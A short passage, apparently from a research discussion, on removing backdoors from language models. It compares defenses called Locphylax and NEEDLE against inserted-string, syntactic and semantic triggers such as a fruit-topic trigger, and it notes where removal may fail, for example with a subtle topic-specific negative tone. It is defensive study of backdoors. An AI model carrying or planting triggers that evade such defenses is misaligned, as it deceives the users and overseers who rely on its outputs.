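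Locphylax might do worse on syntactic triggers because its planted triggers are inserted strings. A model can learn to ignore strange inserted text without changing how it responds to unusual sentence structure. Planting a second sentence template as one of the known triggers would test this. Bouger and colleagues could run a similar test by removing one template and measuring the effect on another.

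Semantic triggers are difficult for NEEDLE because it is hard to find the right comparison. Deleting "BadMagic" from a prompt leaves the same request, but a question about storing lychees is always about fruit. The average difference between fruit prompts and other prompts would contain ordinary knowledge about fruit as well as the backdoor, so an edit that removed it could damage that knowledge. A fixed payload makes this easier because the direction comes from the answers, and the fruit model's odd reply differs sharply from any normal one. A defender could also reduce the problem by comparing the triggered prompts with near-misses, such as questions about vegetables. But if the payload were only a more negative tone on one topic, the answers would differ mostly in subject matter, and the method might remove the topic instead of the bias.
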